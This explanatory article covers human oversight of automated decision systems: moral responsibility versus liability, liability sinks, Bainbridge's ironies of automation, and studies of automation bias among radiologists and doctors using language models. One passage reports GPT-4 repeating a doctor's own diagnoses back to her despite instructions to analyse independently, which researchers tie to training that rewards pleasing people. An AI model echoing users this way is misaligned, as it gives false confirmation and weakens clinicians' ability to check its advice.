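# Human responsibility and oversight for increasingly capable automated decision systems

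## What oversight, responsibility and accountability mean

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people. Hospitals use these systems to spot bleeding on brain scans, governments to distribute benefits, and employers to screen job applicants. Legislators and managers who worry about the results usually respond by keeping a person in charge.

Suppose a program uses a patient's weight and kidney function from the hospital's records to recommend a drug dose, and a doctor signs the order. The dose is more than twice what it should be, and it injures the patient. People will ask who was responsible, but they may mean different things by the question.

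A person is morally responsible for an outcome if it is appropriate to blame or praise them for it. This depends on what they knew and could have done. If a doctor signed off on a program's recommended dose without looking at an on-screen warning about the patient's kidneys, it is appropriate to blame her. But if a technician had connected the program to a table of weights in pounds, which it treated as kilograms, and the screen showed only the final dose, there is little reason to blame the doctor.

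Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to face consequences for it. The doctor owes the patient an explanation even if she did nothing wrong. The chief pharmacist, who never met the patient, may have to explain to the hospital's board why the program went live without a test. Liability is the narrower legal duty to compensate for harm, and a court may place it on the hospital as the doctor's employer. For a single wrong dose, a technician can therefore be to blame while a doctor and a pharmacist are accountable and the hospital is liable.

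Oversight, responsibility and accountability can all properly rest with one person. According to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a survey by three American law professors, that person needs the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Their example is clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. Its makers often specify that it only presents information for the physician to weigh. On that description, the physician keeps authority over the decision and, with it, moral and legal responsibility. However, a physician with forty orders waiting may not have enough time to weigh the information.

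People can also be legally blamed for a system's errors without having had real control over them. Such a person is called a liability sink, or by some legal writers a "liability sponge". Crootof and her co-authors describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let the helmsmen pass steering control between stations without realising it. They missed the notice showing which station had control because it was too small. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law article on the makers of AI products, instead proposes moving liability from the people who use a system to the people who built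 it, whom contract terms now often shield from liability for the harm.

### Degrees of automation

How much anyone can fairly demand of the doctor depends on how much of the decision the software makes. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The dosing program shows why, since predicting how fast a patient will clear a drug harms nobody by itself, but opening the valve on an infusion pump can. The table shows the same program moving from advice to action.

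| What the software does | What people do | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a dose | The doctor chooses a dose and writes the order | In the loop |
| Fills in the order | The doctor must approve it before the pharmacy dispenses the drug | In the loop |
| Adjusts the dose through a pump | A nurse watches a display and can stop the pump | On the loop |
| Sets doses for a whole class of patients | The hospital decides which patients qualify, sets limits and audits the results | Over the loop, setting policy |

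With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and can step in. If software chooses drug doses and the person overseeing it does nothing, the patient gets no drug under the first arrangement and the software's chosen dose under the second. In the most automated arrangement, nobody reviews individual doses, but people are still involved. Jones, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, argues that humans and automated systems depend on each other so thoroughly that humans will always be in the loop in some sense.

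Writers differ on who counts as "in the loop". Crootof and colleagues include anyone who can intervene in an individual decision, even some people whom others would describe as "on" the loop. Their definition does not require the person to be effective, because the laws they study regularly put people into automated processes without checking that they can do the job. They also warn against confusing what a system can do alone with whether a person is involved. For example, a car that can drive itself on every road may still carry someone with a legal incentive to take the wheel.

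Human oversight, the broadest of these terms, covers any arrangement by which people monitor, check, correct or stop an automated system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) classifies oversight by how far the overseer is from the individual case, and one of its examples is software that looks for bleeding on head scans. A radiologist who corrects an error in one patient's report is overseeing in real time. A developer who watches the software's accuracy drift over many scans, and eventually retrains it, works at what the paper calls the systemic level. A compliance officer can go further and order the retraining. Much of this is institutional oversight, which checks whether and how an organisation may use a system rather than checking each output. In the dosing example, a doctor who sees one dose at a time might never notice the misread weights, while a pharmacist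 comparing a month of doses with the previous month's probably would.

### What the person is there to do

Rules that call for a human in the loop rarely state why the human is there. Crootof and colleagues found nine purposes a rule-maker might have in mind, and only some concern getting the decision right.

The obvious purpose of human oversight is to correct errors. A system's output may be wrong, or it may be right in general but wrong for a particular case. For example, a program may estimate the risk of an operation on the assumption that the surgeon can give a blood transfusion, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses one. A person may also correct for bias, as when a system identifies the faces of Black women less accurately than those of white men.

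Michigan's unemployment agency shows both the value and the limits of human review. Without human involvement, its MIDAS software accused claimants of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began to garnish wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, the error rate was lower but still high, at 44 per cent. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so review may not explain the whole gap.

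Resilience is closely related to correction. A person provides it by taking over when the machine breaks down, as a pilot does when an autopilot fails. A person may also provide friction by slowing the system down. For example, regulators could require human approval of every high-frequency trade solely because people are slow.

Other purposes concern the person affected by the decision. The justificatory purpose is to give that person reasons. Someone refused parole or dismissed from a job wants reasons, partly to contest them, and many algorithms cannot provide satisfying ones. The dignitary purpose comes from the idea that letting a machine decide something important about a person treats that person as an object. In its strong form, the mere presence of a human decision-maker shows respect. In a weaker form, which Crootof and her co-authors find easier to accept, the human shows respect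 by doing something useful, such as hearing the affected person's side.

The accountability purpose is to ensure that somebody answers for the result, though in the bad case that person is a liability sink. A person can also be a stand-in, who shows that the organisation has done something about the risks of automation, whether or not it works. The authors call a person kept in the loop to preserve a job a "warm body". They point out that this purpose serves the worker rather than the people affected, and that protecting doctors' jobs would be a bad trade-off if those doctors injured more patients. The last purpose on the list is to act as an interface, as when a physician turns a patient's vague description of symptoms into the formal terms a program needs.

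An arrangement can serve one of these purposes well and fail another completely. A reviewer who is there to correct errors must be able to change the output. One who is there to give honest reasons needs to understand how the software reached its result, but doesn't need the power to alter it. One who is there to absorb liability only needs to be present. The doctor in the dosing example might approve two hundred orders in a shift, at a few seconds each, and let a wrong dose through. The hospital would still have a name on every order, and the patient would still have a person to talk to. A lawyer might call that arrangement a success and a safety officer would not, and they could argue for a long time without noticing that they were judging it by different purposes.

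### Why checking a machine is hard

Crootof and colleagues argue that pairing a person with an automated system produces errors of its own. They call it a trap to assume that the pair will have the strengths of both. People usually justify adding a person on this assumption, reasoning that humans handle context well and machines handle repetition well.

One of them is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system did not flag. Psychologists call the resulting mistakes errors of commission and errors of omission. The doctor commits an error of commission if she signs for the proposed dose despite a laboratory result in front of her that shows failing kidneys. She commits an error of omission if the program does not warn her about a drug interaction, because it has no record of a medicine the patient started yesterday,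 and she assumes there is no problem. Researchers have tested for such errors in experiments with doctors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, draws on three case studies to conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident. Organisations can reduce the bias, but mishaps remain possible, especially when users are under stress.

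The bias is hard to detect from a hospital's own records. An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change the system's output. A reviewer who almost never overrides may have excellent software or may have stopped checking its output. Frequent overrides aren't reliable evidence of careful review either, since people also replace good recommendations with bad ones.

*Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial plants and flight decks by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of why the reviewer's job is so difficult. Bainbridge began with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary, often hard collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These come down to monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

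Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings back and forth around the target. After years of watching a machine do the work, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Losing a skill by leaving the work to a machine is called deskilling. It is a particular problem during a takeover, because something has already gone wrong and the situation probably calls for unusual actions.

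Operators also lose knowledge. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. An operator also needs a mental picture of what the process is doing right now. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. A person who must take over in a hurry has no such picture and decides on minimal information.

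Studies of vigilance have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge observed that making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

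Her most serious objection is that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check the computer's decisions. The computer works faster and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot follow its steps in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the operator's judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is not obvious why it should overrule the computer's.

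Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Designers could make the computer decide by methods, and at a pace, that a person can follow, even if this made it less efficient. Where failure comes within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training.

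Bainbridge reviewed other people's studies rather than running her own experiment. Much of her argument depends on time pressure, and she granted that people with time to think can be impressive problem solvers. Unlike an operator taking over a failing reactor, a doctor signing an order at a desk can in principle stop and look something up. But the problems of losing skill and of judging a system that makes better decisions than she does apply to the doctor nearly unchanged.

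Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, later tied the difficulty to reliability. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016) reports her "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they must. People grow complacent when nothing goes wrong, trust the machine too much and get bored, and all of this gets worse as the machine improves. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), she argued that Bainbridge's warnings still hold for AI and added five new ironies, including that AI systems are hard to understand and their limitations are hard to see.

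Better software can still reduce harm despite this conundrum. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the dosing program is wrong in 50 orders out of 1,000 and the doctor catches 30 of them, so 20 reach patients. An improved version is wrong in only 5 orders out of 1,000, but the doctor, now less alert, catches 1, so 4 reach patients. Patients are safer, yet the doctor contributes almost nothing to their safety, while she still signs the orders and is perhaps just as liable for them. Some philosophers fear that this trend will lead to a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly answer because none had enough control or knowledge.

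Does more automation call for more human accountability, because the software decides more while the people checking it catch fewer of its mistakes, or for less, because people make fewer of the decisions themselves?

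## Doctors reading scans with AI advice

A radiologist reading a mammogram is in a better position to check AI advice than the doctor signing drug orders, because she has the whole image in front of her and has learned to read it without help. Human review should therefore work here if it works anywhere in medicine.

### An experiment with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had in fact chosen the suggestions themselves. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. Low categories mean that a finding looks benign and high ones mean that it looks like cancer, so the category helps determine whether a woman has a biopsy.

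The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
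| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Diagnostic Imaging reported that the inexperienced group had read mammograms for five months on average. The very experienced group averaged more than fifteen years, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The two groups did almost equally well when the AI's advice was correct, so a hospital that judged its radiologists only on those cases could barely have told them apart. The very experienced group did better when the advice was wrong, but still misjudged more than half of those cases.

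The fall in accuracy doesn't measure how much harm the wrong advice did. Dratsch and colleagues compared cases with correct advice to cases with wrong advice, so their figures don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. Correct advice may have raised accuracy in the cases that had it, and the radiologists would probably have misjudged some of the other mammograms even without advice.

Simulating the system let the researchers decide exactly where the errors fell, but it also means that no real product made those errors. Real software might fail mostly on images that people also find hard, in which case a radiologist would be little help, or it might make odd mistakes that a person would spot at once. Also, no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

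Thirty per cent of the advice in the second set was wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, considers this far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. If the very experienced radiologists kept the same accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice, they would read about 71 per cent of all mammograms correctly with a system that was wrong 30 per cent of the time, and about 81 per cent with one that was wrong 3 per cent of the time. But their accuracy might change with the error rate. People who meet an error every few cases have reason to stay suspicious, and Endsley's automation conundrum suggests they would catch a smaller share of rare errors. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level of experience can follow wrong advice about an image they are able to read, but it can't show how often they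 do so in a clinic.

Wrong advice from people may mislead doctors as much as wrong advice from AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their diagnoses became less accurate to a similar extent. On that evidence, a second radiologist who sees the first one's opinion before reading the scan may also be a weak check.

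### Missed cancers and false alarms

Later researchers have used real software and compared each reader's performance with and without it. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested a commercial product on ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately chose a set with many software errors, including 14 cancers that the software had failed to mark and 14 women without cancer in whom it had marked something.

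Of the fourteen cancers that the software missed, the median reader found ten (71 per cent) alone and five or six (39 per cent) with AI. The software had only failed to mark the right place, yet experienced readers using it overlooked cancers that they could find alone.

The readers did better on the false alarms with AI, correctly clearing a median of 39 per cent of these women, compared with 21 per cent alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the software marked three areas, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when reading alone, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them, so even the false alarm may have given them some useful information.

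Both changes mean that readers recalled fewer women. Everyone read without AI first and with it second, so a general reluctance to recall in the second round could explain part of the result. The eye-tracking suggests that the readers also searched differently. On the missed cancers, their gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without. The difference is small, and Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little experience of working with AI.

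In an earlier eye-tracking experiment, however, radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) also reports that they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Looking where the software points could explain the results of both experiments. It saves effort and helps radiologists find cancers when the mark is in the right place, but it makes them more likely to miss tumours elsewhere.

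Experience seems to help most against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. When the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers rated it as normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

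In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found a similar split among 20 trainee radiologists, who read written reports of invented breast cases rather than images. Trainees early in their residency recommended the right next step in 77 per cent of cases when the AI estimate of cancer risk was correct, and in 45 per cent when it was wrong. Advanced trainees stayed at about 90 per cent. However, the wrong estimates differed from the correct ones by at least 33 percentage points, and the advanced trainees noticed that something was off, rating their confidence in the wrong estimates at a median of 1 out of 5.

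### Heatmaps and reading first

Subtler errors are probably harder to notice. A team led by Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, took a real system's recommendations and shifted 30 per cent of them by one category, without telling the six radiologists who used them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36 per cent) when they saw it before reading the scans. Even the most experienced readers followed it in 30 per cent.

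The team then added heatmaps, coloured overlays that show which parts of an image most influenced the software's output. The rate fell by half, to 18 per cent. This is encouraging, but the study had only six readers, and the heatmap session came last of three, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Sánchez is sceptical of such explanations in general, because they only approximate how the software reached its output and may increase trust without helping anyone tell correct outputs from wrong ones. Pesapane shares some of this worry, warning in the opinion article *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing.

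He also advises radiologists to form their own reading before opening the AI's output, and calls this the cheapest protection available. His team's figures only weakly support this. When the radiologists read first and then saw the altered recommendation, they changed a correct reading to a wrong one in 34 per cent of cases, compared with an error rate of 36 per cent when the recommendation came first.

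If the radiologist writes down her reading before seeing the AI's output, the hospital can later count how often the AI changed it and check whether the changes were improvements. But a record of categories alone would miss cases where she had begun to rely on the AI without changing the category. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents who changed a category after seeing AI output gave mixed reasons, including that it had shown them something they had overlooked. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said that they trusted the AI over their own first judgment.

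### Dividing the work

Readers in these experiments encountered an unusual number of errors. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial studied ordinary screening, and its results were much more favourable.

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to either this double reading or screening with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see every score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more.

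*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) covered the whole trial population. Sánchez reports that 6.4 cancers were found per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. If workload means the number of readings, this implies that about one examination in eight went to a second radiologist. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 participants, 1.5 per cent of women in each group had a false alarm, so the gain did not come from recalling healthy women indiscriminately.

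Screening that finds more cancers may still miss others, so Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The researchers had set out to show that the AI group's rate would be no more than 20 per cent higher than the control group's. The result narrowly met that standard, as the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported a 12 per cent reduction, but because the range includes an increase, the trial does not establish any reduction.

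Gommers and colleagues also found that screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 per cent without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer.

The benefit to the women is less clear. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Earlier treatment may have saved some of these women's lives, while others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Sánchez points out that the trial's analyses measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor such overdiagnosis.

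MASAI may have succeeded partly because of how it divided the work. The software's score determined how many radiologists would read an image, and the radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. By contrast, a person who checks every output starts from the machine's answer and decides whether to accept it. Too high a score led to an unnecessary second reading, but even when the score was too low, one radiologist still read the image. The arrangement also directed extra human attention to the examinations where cancer was most likely, which makes sense because people are bad at watching for things that almost never happen.

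Dividing the work doesn't remove automation bias. If the software gives a cancer a score of 2, a radiologist reading alone is in much the same position as Taib's readers were when the software missed a cancer, and no colleague reads the scan after her. MASAI can't show how often such a radiologist overlooked a tumour, because the researchers compared two whole arrangements rather than readers' responses to particular errors. The trial does show that any tumours missed this way did not outweigh the gains elsewhere.

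Another Swedish study avoided the problem. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* describes how researchers led by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute replaced one of the two radiologists with AI. The AI and the remaining radiologist read every mammogram independently, so the radiologist could not follow the AI's output. Together they found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. The AI alone found 246, so the radiologist added fifteen.

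For diabetic eye disease, developers have built software that reads scans without a specialist. Sánchez cites a 900-person trial in which software working alone caught 87 per cent of cases and cleared 91 per cent of the people without the disease.

### When the AI is switched off

Bainbridge feared that plant operators would lose their skills. Sánchez found direct evidence of such deskilling among doctors only in a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues.

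The study concerned colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software helps by marking suspicious spots on the live video. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent, and in another from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent. Most of the extra adenomas found in the first trial were small.

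Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop of six percentage points, which remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences they had recorded.

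The obvious interpretation is that doctors who had grown used to the marks no longer searched as well without them. But the study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Sánchez lists several other possible causes: detection rates might already have been falling for unrelated reasons, patients in the second period might have been less likely to have adenomas, and the season might have made a difference, since each period lasted only three months. The researchers could adjust only for what the records contained. A comparison with similar centres that did not introduce AI over the same months would have helped rule out some of these causes.

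Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have looked less carefully, or the centres may have organised unaided examinations differently once most people expected the software to be running. A hospital might restore lost skill through regular practice without AI, but a doctor who has become less careful may only need feedback on her results. The study also can't show whether the effect lasts or whether it occurs in other specialties.

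A decline of this kind could matter little for patients examined with AI, because the randomised trials found gains larger than six points, but it would matter when the software fails. MASAI's arrangement raises a similar concern. Cutting readings by 44 per cent gives radiologists less practice, and the programme would need nearly twice as many readings if it had to go back to the old system.

### The specialist as a check

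A specialist can catch errors in AI advice about a scan, but some are easier to catch than others. She can check a false alarm in seconds by looking at the marked spot. To catch a cancer the software missed, she has to search the whole image as thoroughly as she would without the software, which gives up much of the time it was meant to save. Experience helps her recognize false alarms far more reliably than it helps her find missed cancers.

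Dratsch suggested in RSNA's press release that radiologists who feel accountable for their own decisions may show less automation bias, and Gommers made a similar point in RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*. This is plausible, but none of the experiments described here compared radiologists who felt accountable with those who did not. If it is true, it would be a reason to keep doctors answerable even as the software improves.

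The check may be weaker still when the doctor both makes and reads the image. In *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review of AI for lumps in the thyroid gland, Li and Wang (2026) distinguish experiments on stored ultrasound images from live scanning, where the operator selects the images that the software receives. If the operator leaves out the suspicious part of a lump, the software never receives an image of it, and both are likely to make the same mistake. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, nobody has yet run an experiment that gives ultrasound operators wrong AI advice while they scan.

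An update to the software or the X-ray machine can make the AI less accurate, and even a careful radiologist has little chance of noticing. At the rates found in MASAI, she comes across about six cancers in every thousand mammograms, so she could read for months before an increase in missed ones became apparent. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of images that represents its own patients. These tests could reveal the decline without relying on any one radiologist to notice it.

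## Doctors diagnosing with language models

A radiologist can check a false alarm by looking at the spot the software marked. The output of a language model, software that answers written questions with written text, is harder to check. Sánchez argues that checking a model's proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching it unaided. The doctor may also be worse at diagnosis than the model. Models working alone have scored higher than doctors on written cases, and it is not obvious what a doctor's review can add when the model is right more often.

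### Doctors with and without GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual sources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other half had only the usual sources. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

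For each case, the doctor listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 scored the answers. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The data are compatible with an effect ranging from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, so GPT-4 may have helped a little, but a large benefit is unlikely.

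The researchers also ran GPT-4 on the cases without a doctor, and its median score was 92 per cent. The doctors with access to it still scored only about as well as colleagues with a search engine. Transcripts survived for 22 of these 25 doctors, and all 22 had used GPT-4.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have prompted GPT-4 poorly. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while the doctors typed whatever they liked. GPT-4 may also have given the doctors good answers that they rejected. A hospital could fix the first problem by writing the prompts itself, but the second would need a different remedy. The trial did not measure how much either contributed.

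GPT-4's score of 92 per cent is a share of the available points, not of patients diagnosed correctly. Fifteen of the nineteen points for each case were for listing plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them, and an empty box earned nothing. A doctor who is confident of the diagnosis and short of time may write less than a language model and lose points for it. The trial was too small to show whether doctors with GPT-4 did better on the final diagnosis alone than those without it.

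The researchers warn against concluding that GPT-4 should diagnose patients by itself. It was given summaries a few paragraphs long, written by other clinicians who had already questioned and examined the patients. That work is a large part of diagnosis, and in a clinic somebody would have to do it before the model had a good summary to work from.

The result also did not hold for every task. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial of 92 doctors at the same three institutions, who answered questions about how to manage a patient. These questions often had no single right answer, and doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on them than doctors without it.

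### Changing who goes first

Several of the same researchers then tried to design a better way for doctors and GPT-4 to work together. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) wrote instructions that made GPT-4 analyse each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's and criticise both. They used the same cases and scoring as the earlier trial. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's analysis before they answered. The other 43 answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise.

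| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI's analysis | 75% |
| The same doctors after revising | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| The AI alone | 87% to 90%, depending on the calculation |

Both arrangements therefore worked better than the ordinary chatbot doctors were given in 2023. However, the doctors who revised their answers saw each case twice, which might have improved some scores even without AI. The comparison between the two trials is even weaker, because the doctors in the later one had more experience with AI. The published version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), describes its results as a source of hypotheses rather than confirmation.

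On this test, the doctors scored considerably better with the AI's help, but neither group outscored the AI alone. There is no sign that the doctors' input improved the AI's answers.

The order of work made little difference to the overall score, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 per cent better. This complicates Pesapane's advice that radiologists form their own reading before they open the AI's output. Doctors who have already committed to an answer are probably less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it is good or bad. Nobody planted errors in this trial, so it was much better suited to showing the drawback of answering first than the benefit.

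Another drawback of having doctors answer first was that their answers influenced GPT-4's analysis. The researchers had told GPT-4 to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the text it received already included that answer. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in GPT-4's analysis 48 per cent of the time when it had received the doctor's answer and 3 per cent of the time when it had not. Everett and colleagues connect this to training methods that reward models for pleasing people.

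A doctor who gives a language model her three diagnoses and sees it list the same three will naturally take this as confirmation, when the model may only be repeating hers. A hospital could avoid this by sending the model the case without her answer and combining the two answers afterwards.

The AI also made some answers worse. Among the doctors who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. The system could also give different diagnoses to two doctors who entered the same case, and in 10 per cent of the cases where the doctor went first, it left out the comparison it was supposed to display. This inconsistency makes it harder for a reviewer to learn which kinds of case the system gets wrong.

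### Advice with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues tested how a language model's wrong advice affects doctors' diagnoses. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

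The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify* (2025), the errors were subtle, but a trained doctor should have been able to identify them. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

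| Recommendations | Average reasoning score | Leading diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| Errors in three of six cases | 73.3% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the errors lowered the doctors' reasoning scores by 14 points and their accuracy on the leading diagnosis by 18 points. These averages include the three cases in which the second group's advice was sound. If that group did as well as the other on those three cases, it must have named the correct leading diagnosis in only about 62 per cent of the cases with errors.

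The course did not fully protect these doctors, but it may still have helped. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show how untrained doctors would have done. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so, like the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, it doesn't isolate the harm of bad advice.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a way to reduce the harm. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice again contained planted errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings averaged the output of three language models from different families. Doctors who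 saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher, though the true gain could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

This result is promising because a warning about a particular case gives the doctor a reason to spend her time there. But the researchers inserted the errors themselves, which may have made them easy for other models to detect. If ChatGPT makes its own mistake on a hard case, the other models may make the same one, and the doctor would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

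Doctors may also behave differently when they have a patient in front of them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a voice-based system that made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning a simulated patient, and it reported signs of overreliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a trial with real patients, compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessments with the notes of doctors who had not. It found no systematic difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The doctors who received the assessments evidently did not copy them wholesale, but they may have ignored them.

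### A model that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, clinicians diagnose and treat patients, and a language model checks their work. Many of the clinicians are clinical officers, who see patients on their own much as nurse practitioners do.

Before using language models, Penda had decision trees in its record system that gave reminders about some common conditions, but they could not cover the variety of patients who came in. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes a version of Penda's language-model tool in which the clinician pressed a button and chose one of four prompts. This version could miss mistakes, because a clinician who doesn't suspect one has little reason to press the button.

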